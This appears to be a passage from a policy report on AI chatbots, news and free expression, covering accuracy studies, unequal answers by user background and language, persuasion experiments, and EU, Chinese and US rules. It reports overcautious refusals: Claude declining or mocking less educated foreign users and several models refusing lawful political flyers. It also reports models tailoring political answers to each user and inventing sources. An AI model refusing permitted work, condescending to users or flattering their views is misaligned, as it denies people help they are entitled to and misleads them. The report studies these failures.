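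Estimates of how many people use AI to get news vary widely depending on what the survey asks. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports a figure from the media regulator Ofcom that is about five times the Reuters Institute's. The institute counted only standalone chatbots used in the past week, which leaves out AI summaries in search results and may explain part of the gap.

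People who get news from chatbots mostly have other sources to compare it with. The Reuters Institute classes 38% of them as "news lovers", who follow the news closely through many outlets, compared with 22% of everyone surveyed. Only 1% of all respondents call AI their main source of news. But anyone who uses a search engine may see an AI summary without choosing to, and the people who depend on AI for facts may be less able to check its answers. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) found that older users in Italy, who had the weakest digital skills, relied on chatbots most for factual information.

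People use AI more for convenience than for reliability. Simon reports that 64% gave faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, while only 21% said it was more reliable than other sources. Even so, 75% of those who asked AI factual questions trusted the answers. Among people who get news from chatbots, 42% told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through to the original source, though they may overstate this.

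### How accurate the news answers are

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. For the study, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They then judged about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact.

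The EBU (2025) found at least one significant problem in 45% of the AI answers it assessed. Sourcing was the most common failure, with serious problems in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20%. In one case, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after he had died.

Gemini did far worse than the other assistants, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. Most of the difference came from sourcing, where Gemini had serious problems in 72% of its answers and each of the others in under 25%. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems was 37%, down from 51% in a study it had run earlier that year.

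A companion guide from the EBU and BBC lists sourcing errors in assistants' answers, including invented links, false statements that a source is unavailable, and stories credited to an outlet that only republished them. These errors prevent readers from checking an answer and deprive the original reporters of credit. But the study can't show which outlets the assistants favour or leave out by default, because the journalists' prompts asked them to use the participating broadcaster's material where possible.

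The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since AI companies use their journalism and compete for their audiences. The study didn't grade ordinary news articles by the same criteria, so it doesn't show how much worse the assistants are. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, although developers have since replaced most of the models.

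More accurate models would not solve every problem. In *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, Jordaan (2026) describes chatbots that get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, subtly making conspiracy theories seem legitimate. Checking answers only for false statements would miss this problem.

### The same question from different people

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) varied who was asking, which the broadcasters' test did not do. They gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 a short biography of an invented user, followed by a multiple-choice question. They used 1,000 school science questions and 817 designed to catch common misconceptions. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly in one version of the experiment.

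| Invented user | Claude Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| Highly educated American | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| Highly educated Iranian | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| Less educated American | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Less educated Iranian | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude scored about the same for the educated Iranian as for the educated American, and only slightly lower for the less educated American. For the less educated Iranian, it scored 26 points lower than with no biography. GPT-4's scores barely changed in this version of the test, though its science scores fell by two or three points for less educated users in another. Llama's scores fell with every biography, including the educated American's, so they are weak evidence that it does worse specifically for disadvantaged users.

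Claude lost some points by refusing to answer, since refusals counted as failures to answer correctly. Across the wider set of experiments, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.6% of questions that came without a biography. It declined to tell a man from a Russian village when ovulation usually occurs and suggested discussing something closer to his interests, such as fishing. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged about 44% of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking, compared with under 1% for highly educated users.

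The biographies may have exaggerated the effect. A language model wrote many of them in caricatured English ("not much school there, so book learning not my strong"). In several published answers, Claude seems to have played the person described, speaking of "my village" and imitating the user's grammar. Playing the user would still be a failure to answer, but a different one from deciding that a villager shouldn't have the information. Few real users introduce themselves this way, although a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may learn the same details.

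Newer studies have found smaller differences, mostly in the quality of answers. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) asked two models for career advice on behalf of eight identity groups. Neither model refused anyone, and the answers were about equally long, but their tone varied. Career advice gives a model little reason to refuse, so this doesn't rule out unequal refusals on subjects such as weapons or reproductive health. *DischargeSim* (2025) simulated conversations with patients leaving hospital and found that models communicated less well with less educated patients, though the accuracy of the information hardly changed. Patients may be unable to act on accurate advice if the model explains it badly.

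The way people write also affects what they receive. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real Chinese requests for writing help and had a model translate each into English at several levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open models, and an LLM judge rated the answers on a five-point scale. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes into their answers, but poorly organised prompts with a limited vocabulary tended to produce answers with the same weaknesses.

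When one aspect of a prompt's fluency improved by one point on a four-point scale, the quality of the answer rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points. Making a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.21 points. If the relationship is linear, moving from the bottom to the top of the scale on one aspect would raise quality by 0.12 to 0.42 points, and the upper figure is about the same as the gain from making a model 100 times larger.

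Part of this gap may reflect missing information rather than prejudice against foreign-sounding English. One of the aspects was how fully the writer developed the request, and any assistant would struggle with a vague one. Model-written imitations of learners' English may also differ from real learners' writing. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) found a similar problem with Amazon's shopping chatbot Rufus, which was more often unsure or wrong when prompts were in minority dialects.

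### The same question in different languages

State-controlled media can make a model's answers in some languages more favourable to a government, while a lack of good training text can make answers worse. In *Better to Ask in English*, Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 health questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. The answers were most accurate and most consistent in English.

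The same gap has appeared in election information. For *Generative AI and Elections* (2023), the non-profits AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch asked Microsoft's Bing Chat about elections in Switzerland and two German states. They found factual errors in 37% of its German answers and 20% of its English ones. A German-speaking voter would therefore have got more accurate information about a local election by asking in English. Both studies used models from 2023, and current models are much better in major languages.

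Technical limits can widen the gap. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) tested ChatGPT with users in Nepal. The researchers capped the length of GPT-3.5's answers in tokens, and 65% of the answers stopped mid-sentence. Models have usually split Nepali script into more tokens than English, so a cap that allows a full answer in English may cut off the same answer in Nepali. None of the sampled GPT-4 answers were incomplete.

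Some people seem to respond by switching to English. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found that English was particularly overrepresented in countries where models handle the main language poorly. Switching is only possible for people who know some English. It helps those who know it well, but many of them are then writing in their second language, which Zhou and colleagues found can lead to worse answers.

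### Writing with a model's suggestions

A biased writing assistant can affect what people say in their own name. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The writers could ignore the suggestions.

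According to independent judges who read the posts, people whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that it is good for society. An assistant that opposed social media had a similar effect in the other direction. The writers' answers to a later survey also moved towards the assistant's view, and many had not noticed that the assistant was one-sided.

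The change in the posts doesn't by itself show persuasion, because a paid participant may accept a suggestion to finish sooner. The survey is better evidence that opinions changed, but participants took it straight after the task, and it covered one question on which many people have no firm view. GPT-3 is also long out of date, and a newer model would write more convincing suggestions, though its default slant would usually be much weaker than the one the researchers built in.

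Autocomplete suggestions can change a writer's style and subject even when they don't promote an opinion. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) describes a study in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote about topics such as a favourite food or festival, with and without an autocomplete tool. The tool often suggested pizza or Christmas. When an Indian participant began typing the name of the actor Shah Rukh Khan, it might suggest an American celebrity.

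The Indian participants kept about 25% of the suggestions and the Americans about 19%. A classifier could tell the two groups' essays apart about 91% of the time when people wrote alone and 84% when they used the tool, as the Indian participants' writing moved towards American style. Each suggestion also saved the Indian participants less time, partly because they had to make corrections more often. AAE writers face a similar problem when autocomplete favours standard English, since they too must do extra work to keep their own voice.

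### Persuasion in conversation

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. In one task, participants gave their opinions on little-known policies before and after talking to the chatbot. In another, they acted as a mayor dividing money between schools, welfare, public safety and services for veterans.

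Participants who used a partisan chatbot were significantly more likely to move towards its position, even when it opposed their own party. Those who said they knew more about AI tended to move less, but this link was weak. The researchers told the partisan chatbots to respond as a radical Democrat or Republican and chose policies that few participants knew about, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a mild slant affects firm opinions.

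Larger experiments better show how much a conversation can change people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with a total of 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. The most persuasive set-up moved opinion by 15.9 points on a 100-point scale. In the conversations they followed up, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

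Training a model to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to each person mattered much less. The models persuaded mainly by supplying many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Users who are impressed by the amount of evidence may therefore be most at risk of being misled.

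Opinions about candidates are harder to change. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on this before three national elections. In the United States, with 2,306 participants, a chatbot promoting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one promoting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger, at about 10 points for opposition voters.

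### What the experiments mean for elections

These studies show that a chatbot can change some people's stated opinions, but not that chatbots have changed the outcome of an election or the opinions of a whole country. The researchers paid people to take part in political conversations that many would avoid or soon leave in ordinary life.

Suppose a conversation moves someone 10 points on a 100-point scale and 40% of the effect lasts until the election. If one voter in 20 has such a conversation, the average shift across all voters is only 0.2 points. Both sides could also use chatbots, and their effects might largely cancel out.

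The slants of popular chatbots are less likely to cancel out, because most of the models in recent tests lean the same way. People also encounter that slant repeatedly while asking about other things. Each answer probably has a far smaller effect than in the persuasion experiments, but small effects could add up over several years. They could also fade as quickly as they build, or be too weak to matter beside the influence of news, friends and family. Testing this would require assigning people to differently slanted chatbots for months and measuring their opinions long afterwards.

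### Dependence on a few models

Some researchers worry less about persuasion in any one direction than about many people using the same few systems. A reader can compare ten newspapers that each leave out a different fact, but millions of people who get their answers from one model may all miss the same fact, and another company's similar model may leave it out too. An error in the model or a change in the developer's policy can also affect every product built on that model at once.

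The comparison with newspapers may overstate how varied people's sources used to be, however. Many people read one newspaper or none, and a few search engines and broadcasters already had great influence over what the public saw. Most chatbot news users still follow several outlets. But in the research behind Simon's figures, people who use AI for information said their use of news sites had fallen, and their use of search engines had fallen further. The future of news outlets matters because a chatbot can offer a wide range of views only while somebody continues to report and publish them.

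Chatbots could also divide public debate instead of making it more uniform. Models adjust their political answers to the apparent views of the person asking, so a conservative and a liberal may each receive an answer that suits them. Both dangers can exist at once, since a model might use the same phrases and examples for everyone while agreeing with each user about politics.

Despite these worries, there is good evidence that people use AI to access information they would otherwise struggle with. Among people who get news from chatbots, 36% told the Reuters Institute that they use them to summarise complicated stories, 33% to translate news into their preferred language, and around 30% to make news easier to understand. A chatbot can give someone who can't read a court judgment, or a newspaper in the language of the country they have moved to, access to material that was already public.

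Writing help can be just as valuable. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks from their occupations and let half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and evaluators rated their work 18% higher. Weaker writers gained the most, which narrowed the gap with stronger writers.

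This changes how one should judge the unequal answers described earlier. A less fluent user may get a worse letter from a chatbot than a fluent user would, but a much better one than they could have written alone. Zhou and colleagues compared users with each other and did not measure how well the less fluent users would have done without a model. The inequality is still unfair, especially if public offices or employers come to expect AI-quality writing from everyone, but it isn't a reason to think that disadvantaged users would be better off without the tool.

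Persuasive chatbots can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. It is less clear that such conversations teach people to judge other claims for themselves. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a three-country experiment with a scripted fact-checking chatbot, found an initial advantage but cautions against assuming it lasts. The experiment also relied on people's own reports of what they would share.

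Individual users can benefit while the range of public expression shrinks. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as better, and the least creative writers improved most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to each other than the ones people had written alone. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, and none could tell from their own story that the stories were becoming more alike.

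## Human rights standards and the duties of AI companies

Human rights treaties bind governments and apply to companies only indirectly, but they contain the most widely accepted test for whether a limit on speech is justified. UN experts, European institutions and the Oversight Board have begun to apply that test to generative models.

### The Article 19 test

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights treats opinion and expression differently. The freedom to hold opinions is absolute, so no government may interfere with it for any reason. Governments may restrict the freedom to seek, receive and impart information, but only if the restriction meets three conditions:

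- **Provided by law.** A law must authorise the restriction and be clear enough for people to know what it forbids.
- **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
- **Necessary and proportionate.** The aim must require the restriction, and no milder measure would achieve it.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the Covenant, gives political speech especially strong protection. The Oversight Board cites the committee's General Comment No. 34 for the view that laws punishing criticism of the authorities are incompatible with the Covenant. Such laws are still common. The Board also cites UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, which counts 160 countries where defamation is a crime, though many of them rarely enforce these laws.

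### A law against insulting a king

Gemini 3 Pro cited a lèse-majesté law when it refused to write a flyer against Thailand's king for a user in Australia, and it may have been following that law.

The refusal fails the first condition. Thailand has such a law, but it has no force in Australia, and no Australian law forbids the flyer. A user in Australia therefore could not learn from the law that the model would refuse.

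Under the second condition, shielding a ruler from all criticism is not a legitimate aim, and it is different from protecting a person's reputation. The law might still pass in principle, because a defender could cite the king's reputation or public order in Thailand, and both are on the list of legitimate aims.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. A king could answer false accusations with an ordinary defamation claim, so protecting his reputation does not require imprisoning people for every insult. Even someone who accepted the law within Thailand would struggle to justify refusing users in Australia, because the company could limit the refusal to users in Thailand.

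A call to kill the king would be different, because laws against inciting violence can be precise and they protect other people's rights. Declining to write the call is also almost the only way a model can avoid contributing to the incitement.

Strictly, the test applies to what governments do, so the reason the model refused matters. If Thailand had ordered Google to block criticism worldwide, the order would be a restriction and would fail the test. If the model had learned to refuse from its training text, no government would have restricted this user, and the test would only be a benchmark for Google's conduct.

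### What the Guiding Principles ask of companies

The UN Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. Due diligence is central to the principles. A company should look for ways its activities could harm people's rights, act on what it finds, check whether the action worked and report on it.

Principle 19 extends this responsibility to harm linked to a company through its business relationships. The Board takes this to mean that a developer should address refusals in its clients' products and help those clients understand why they occur. Under Principle 23, a company should look for ways to honour human rights when local law conflicts with them. A developer operating in Thailand might have to obey the lèse-majesté law, but it could interpret the law narrowly and tell users why the model refused.

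For representation bias, due diligence could include testing a model before release with paired prompts about different countries, in several languages and dialects. The developer would investigate any gaps, try to correct them and publish the results.

The Guiding Principles can't force a company to do this, since they create no court and impose no fines. The Board notes that Google's AI principles and Anthropic's original constitution for Claude refer to human rights. Outsiders can cite such a reference as a commitment, but it doesn't show that the company runs the tests.

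Governments can turn these expectations into binding law, and in Europe they may have a duty to do so. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026) notes that the European Convention on Human Rights sometimes requires states to protect expression even in dealings between private parties. The European Court of Human Rights has not yet ruled on a generative AI case, so it is unclear how far it would extend this duty.

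### Whether one company's refusal restricts anyone

If Claude won't write a protest flyer, the user can write it by hand or try another model. A printer who turns down a job has not censored the customer, and a company can reasonably claim some freedom to decide what its product will write. On this view, the right to free expression protects people from interference but doesn't entitle them to a particular company's help.

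Suzor argues, however, that these refusals restrict the expression of all users. Someone using an employer's writing tool, for example, may be unable to switch to another model.

The alternatives help less when different models refuse the same requests. Suppose five models each refuse 30% of requests for political criticism. If their refusals are independent, all five refuse the same request only about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). If they all refuse the same requests, a user who tries every model still fails 30% of the time. The Board's results fall between these extremes. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick refused most or all requests for flyers against the Thai king, while Grok 4 Fast wrote them.

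The Council of Europe finds that the market is most concentrated among companies that build the underlying models, because building them takes the most data, expertise and computing power. More companies adapt these models for particular tasks, but they depend on the few that build them. Smaller specialised models and open-source models reduce this dependence somewhat, though open models can still refuse requests, as Llama does.

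When users can turn to other companies' models, one company's refusal is a weak case of restricted expression. The case is much stronger when most models refuse the same lawful request, or when a government is behind the refusal. The availability of other models also helps only users. Dalits whom an image generator portrays as animals gain nothing by switching to another generator, because other people are making the pictures.

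### What official bodies now recommend

On 24 October 2025, the free-expression experts of the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights issued the *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*. They warn that biased data and opaque training could make expression more uniform and erase linguistic and cultural diversity.

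The experts want governments to require due diligence at every stage of an AI system's life, with outside scrutiny, and to address market concentration. They also call for public funding of models that prioritize linguistic and cultural diversity. Any restriction on AI-generated speech would still have to pass the three-part test and should not suppress legitimate political commentary or satire.

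The Joint Declaration's most far-reaching claim is that AI intrudes on the absolute right to hold opinions when it undermines people's autonomy through manipulation they have not consented to. The writing assistant that changed users' views about social media, often without their noticing its bias, might be an example. But people seldom consent explicitly to the influence of a newspaper or a friend either. An absolute right allows no exceptions, so it matters a great deal where influence becomes manipulation, and the Joint Declaration doesn't define this precisely.

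The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, warns that badly designed filters in generative AI can amount to censorship, while inadequate moderation can help hate speech spread. It also considers the unsettled question of whether text written with AI deserves the same protection as other human expression. It suggests weighing factors such as how far a person controlled the process and how closely the output reflects their intent. By those criteria, a flyer whose target and message the user chose has a better claim to protection than a post that an AI agent wrote on its own.

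Neither document is binding. The Council of Europe's media committee adopted the guidance note in December 2025, according to the Council's *New Guidance Note on Generative AI Implications for Freedom of Expression*. Representatives of the member governments "took note" of it on 8 April 2026, according to the Council's *Meeting of the Ministers' Deputies on 8 April 2026*. Taking note is weaker than adopting a formal recommendation to governments.

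### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act, one of two binding EU laws that bear on these risks, places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights, elections and children. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes this as a first for an AI chatbot.

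OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the duties include independent audits and data access for outside researchers. OpenAI will also have to assess risks to media pluralism, which could include how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources.

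It is less clear whether the duties cover answers that involve no web search. The designation is based on ChatGPT's 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, a figure that counts users of its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the ordinary chat function might count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. If it doesn't, the law could cover a biased news summary drawn from web search but not a refusal to write a flyer.

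The duties can also conflict. OpenAI may find it easiest to reduce the risk of election disinformation by refusing more political requests, which would increase the risk to free expression. The Future of Free Speech criticises the EU's systemic-risk rules as poorly defined. Vague duties tend to make a company cautious when it expects more trouble over a harmful answer than over a needless refusal.

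The EU AI Act requires companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which the Act defines to include harm to fundamental rights. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

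Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that these systems include AI used in employment, education and credit decisions. The delay therefore affects tools that might rank job applicants unfairly because of their dialect. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists the rules that took effect in December 2026.

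| EU rule | Applies from | Relevance to representation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Could cover serious risks to free expression |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Doesn't reveal slant or missing views |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 | Identifies AI content but not its bias |
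| Extra Digital Services Act duties for ChatGPT | January 2027 | Risk assessments, audits and data access |
| High-risk rules for uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Could cover dialect bias in decisions about people |

Enforcement against bias in model outputs has barely begun. The European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, updated on 6 November 2026, shows no action on ChatGPT since its designation. The closest case is an investigation of X over Grok, which opened in January 2026 and has no outcome on the list. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the investigation followed the spread of sexualised images on X, so it isn't a test of political slant.

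Under the AI Act, the European Commission first checks compliance through technical discussions with developers. These discussions may fix some problems faster than a formal case, but users may never learn what the regulators found. The regulators may also be understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

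### How six jurisdictions compare

In October 2025, The Future of Free Speech ranked six jurisdictions by how well their laws and policies protect free expression in generative AI. It considered rules on political speech, hate speech, defamation, explicit content and copyright, as well as measures that support expression, such as AI education.

| Rank | Jurisdiction | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
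| 1 | United States | Few restrictions on AI content and strong constitutional protection |
| 2 | European Union | Strong rights in principle, but broad hate speech rules |
| 3 | Brazil | Strong constitutional protection, but more intervention against online harms |
| 4 | South Korea | Strict use of defamation law |
| 5 | India | No dedicated AI law, and a risk of selective enforcement under existing laws |
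| 6 | China | Strict state control of AI content |

The think tank also has doubts about bills and laws meant to balance these interests. Brazil's proposed AI law names free expression and pluralism as guiding principles, but critics say its vague definitions could discourage lawful speech. South Korea modelled its AI Basic Act on the EU's law, and the think tank finds it doesn't always balance regulation and risk.

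The ranking measures legal freedom, which doesn't guarantee that models will treat people equally. The United States came first, yet in the Board's test several American models were far more likely to criticise some governments than others. The ranking also predates ChatGPT's designation and the Commission's new powers under the AI Act, so the EU's position could change once there is a record of enforcement.

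### Remedies

The Board's proposal to tell users why a model refused has a precedent at Meta, which in 2024 followed the Board's advice and began telling users when it had removed their posts because of a government request. AI companies could similarly tell users when a filter caused a refusal. For refusals learned in training, a developer could instead publish the subjects that its model refused unusually often in tests. This wouldn't explain an individual refusal, but it would alert users and business clients that another model might answer.

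Companies could also disclose what governments ask of them. Meta, Google and X already publish information about requests to remove content. The Board wants AI companies to report requests that affect a model at any stage, from training to use after release, and to tell users when informal pressure has influenced an answer. Such reports would reveal government demands to change a model, but not changes a company made in advance to avoid trouble or the influence of state media in training data, since neither involves a request.

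Audits are more promising because they can detect unequal treatment whatever its cause. Auditors with access to training records or earlier versions of a model could also look for the cause, which the Board's test could not establish. The Council of Europe recommends national observatories with independent experts and permanent facilities for testing. Auditors would still have to choose a standard and state it, because a model can pass one and fail another. Their independence also matters, because a government that controlled them could use audits to promote its own views.

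Data transparency would help researchers investigate the causes of representation bias. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A summary could show heavy reliance on a few sources or languages, but it may be too general to show which dialects a filter removed or how much state media remained. It also wouldn't show how human judges shaped the model afterwards. The Council of Europe therefore wants independent bodies to have access to the data for audits, and more transparency about both pretraining and fine-tuning data.

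The Council of Europe suggests publicly funded models and a right to move one's chat history to another service, to give people more choice. A user who switches may otherwise lose months of saved context. But moving the history also gives the new model the clues that led the old one to tailor its political answers, so people who switch to hear a different view may need the option to transfer only part of it.

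## Government rules on the viewpoints of models

Human rights law limits how far a government may control models' answers, but China and the United States have both made rules about the viewpoints in those answers. China requires political conformity from the generative AI services it allows the public to use. The US government sets conditions on the models it buys, and has proposed treating some slant in other models as consumer deception.

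### China's content duties

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values". It forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the country's image, encourages separatism or undermines social stability. It also bans obscenity, false and harmful information, and content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred.

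Other duties in the Measures would be less controversial elsewhere. Providers must try to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and other traits, and must take steps to make output more accurate. An April 2023 draft required output to be "true and accurate", but the regulators softened this because no developer could guarantee it. They did not soften the political duties in the same way, and accurate output can still breach those duties. For example, a true account of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre could count as harming the country's image.

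A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, delete it, correct the model (by retraining, for example) and report the matter to the authorities. The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or a company's internal tools. The Measures can still affect users abroad if a developer trains the restrictions into the model.

### Testing before release

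In China, services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In February 2024, a standards committee published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which turned the general duties into numerical tests. The document lists 31 risks, eight of which concern core socialist values.

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
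|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

Because of the last test, a developer can't pass by training a model to refuse every political question. Some of the questions a model should answer are about China's political system and history, so it has to discuss these subjects in terms the authorities accept. This may be one reason DeepSeek's models gave favourable opinions of China's authorities in the Oversight Board's test instead of always refusing.

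Developers must also reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. Pan and Xu had trouble separating the effects of regulation from those of training data. This rule suggests that the two overlap, since it limits which data developers may use.

Providers can run the tests themselves or hire someone else, and then submit the results to the regulator. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were also putting their own questions to models from companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba.

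China has since added to these rules. Providers have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and a national standard based on the 2024 document took effect that November. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law added a provision on AI in January 2026. None of these changes removed the political duties imposed in 2023.

### The American purchasing rule

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. It gives Gemini's historically false pictures as an example of the problem, and allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

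- **Truth-seeking.** A model should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model should be a nonpartisan tool. Its developer should not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

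The second principle would apply equally to a right-wing slant, but the order's examples, which include "critical race theory", "transgenderism" and "systemic racism", are all associated with the left. Answering a factual question could require a model to discuss any of these, and the order contains no guidance on how to distinguish an accurate description of such an idea from an endorsement.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on 11 December 2025 in a memo called *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. New contracts for language models must require compliance with the two principles, and agencies should add similar terms to existing contracts where feasible.

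The guidance relies mostly on documents from the seller. At a minimum, an agency should obtain the acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad answers. When the use calls for it, the agency can ask for more, such as details of training, test results and system prompts. Agencies should not demand the model's weights. A seller can therefore satisfy much of the rule by disclosing its choices, without proving that the model is neutral.

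There is little public evidence of how agencies apply the principles. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says that agencies still can't inspect training data or search systems. If so, agencies depend heavily on what sellers choose to tell them.

Critics see political favouritism in the government's purchases. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), point out that the Defense Department awarded xAI a $200 million contract shortly after Grok's "MechaHitler" posts. In February 2026, by contrast, Trump called Anthropic a "woke" company and ordered agencies to stop using its technology. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received awards of the same size in the same summer as xAI. Neither case shows how an agency would judge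 a model's neutrality, because the xAI award came before the executive order and the dispute with Anthropic was mainly about limits on military use.

### From federal contracts to the consumer market

Executive Order 14319 advised the government to be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". Executive Order 14365, signed on the same day as the budget office's memo, intervened more directly by opposing state AI laws in several ways, as Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge the laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding, and asked for draft legislation to override conflicting state rules. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful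 outputs".

The FTC (2026) published its proposal on 1 July after a 2–0 vote and took comments until the end of the month. The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains how the FTC applies this test. AI companies have promised, openly or by implication, that their systems try to do what users ask as accurately as the technology allows. Users therefore don't expect a developer to steer answers towards some other goal, and one that does so without telling them may be deceiving them. The FTC's example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort answers to factual questions to correct "historical injustices".

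The FTC does not consider a model's ordinary mistakes deceptive, such as inventing a court case because of the limits of the technology, unless the company misled people about how often they happen. A company may also steer its model openly, but the notice would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, so a sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough.

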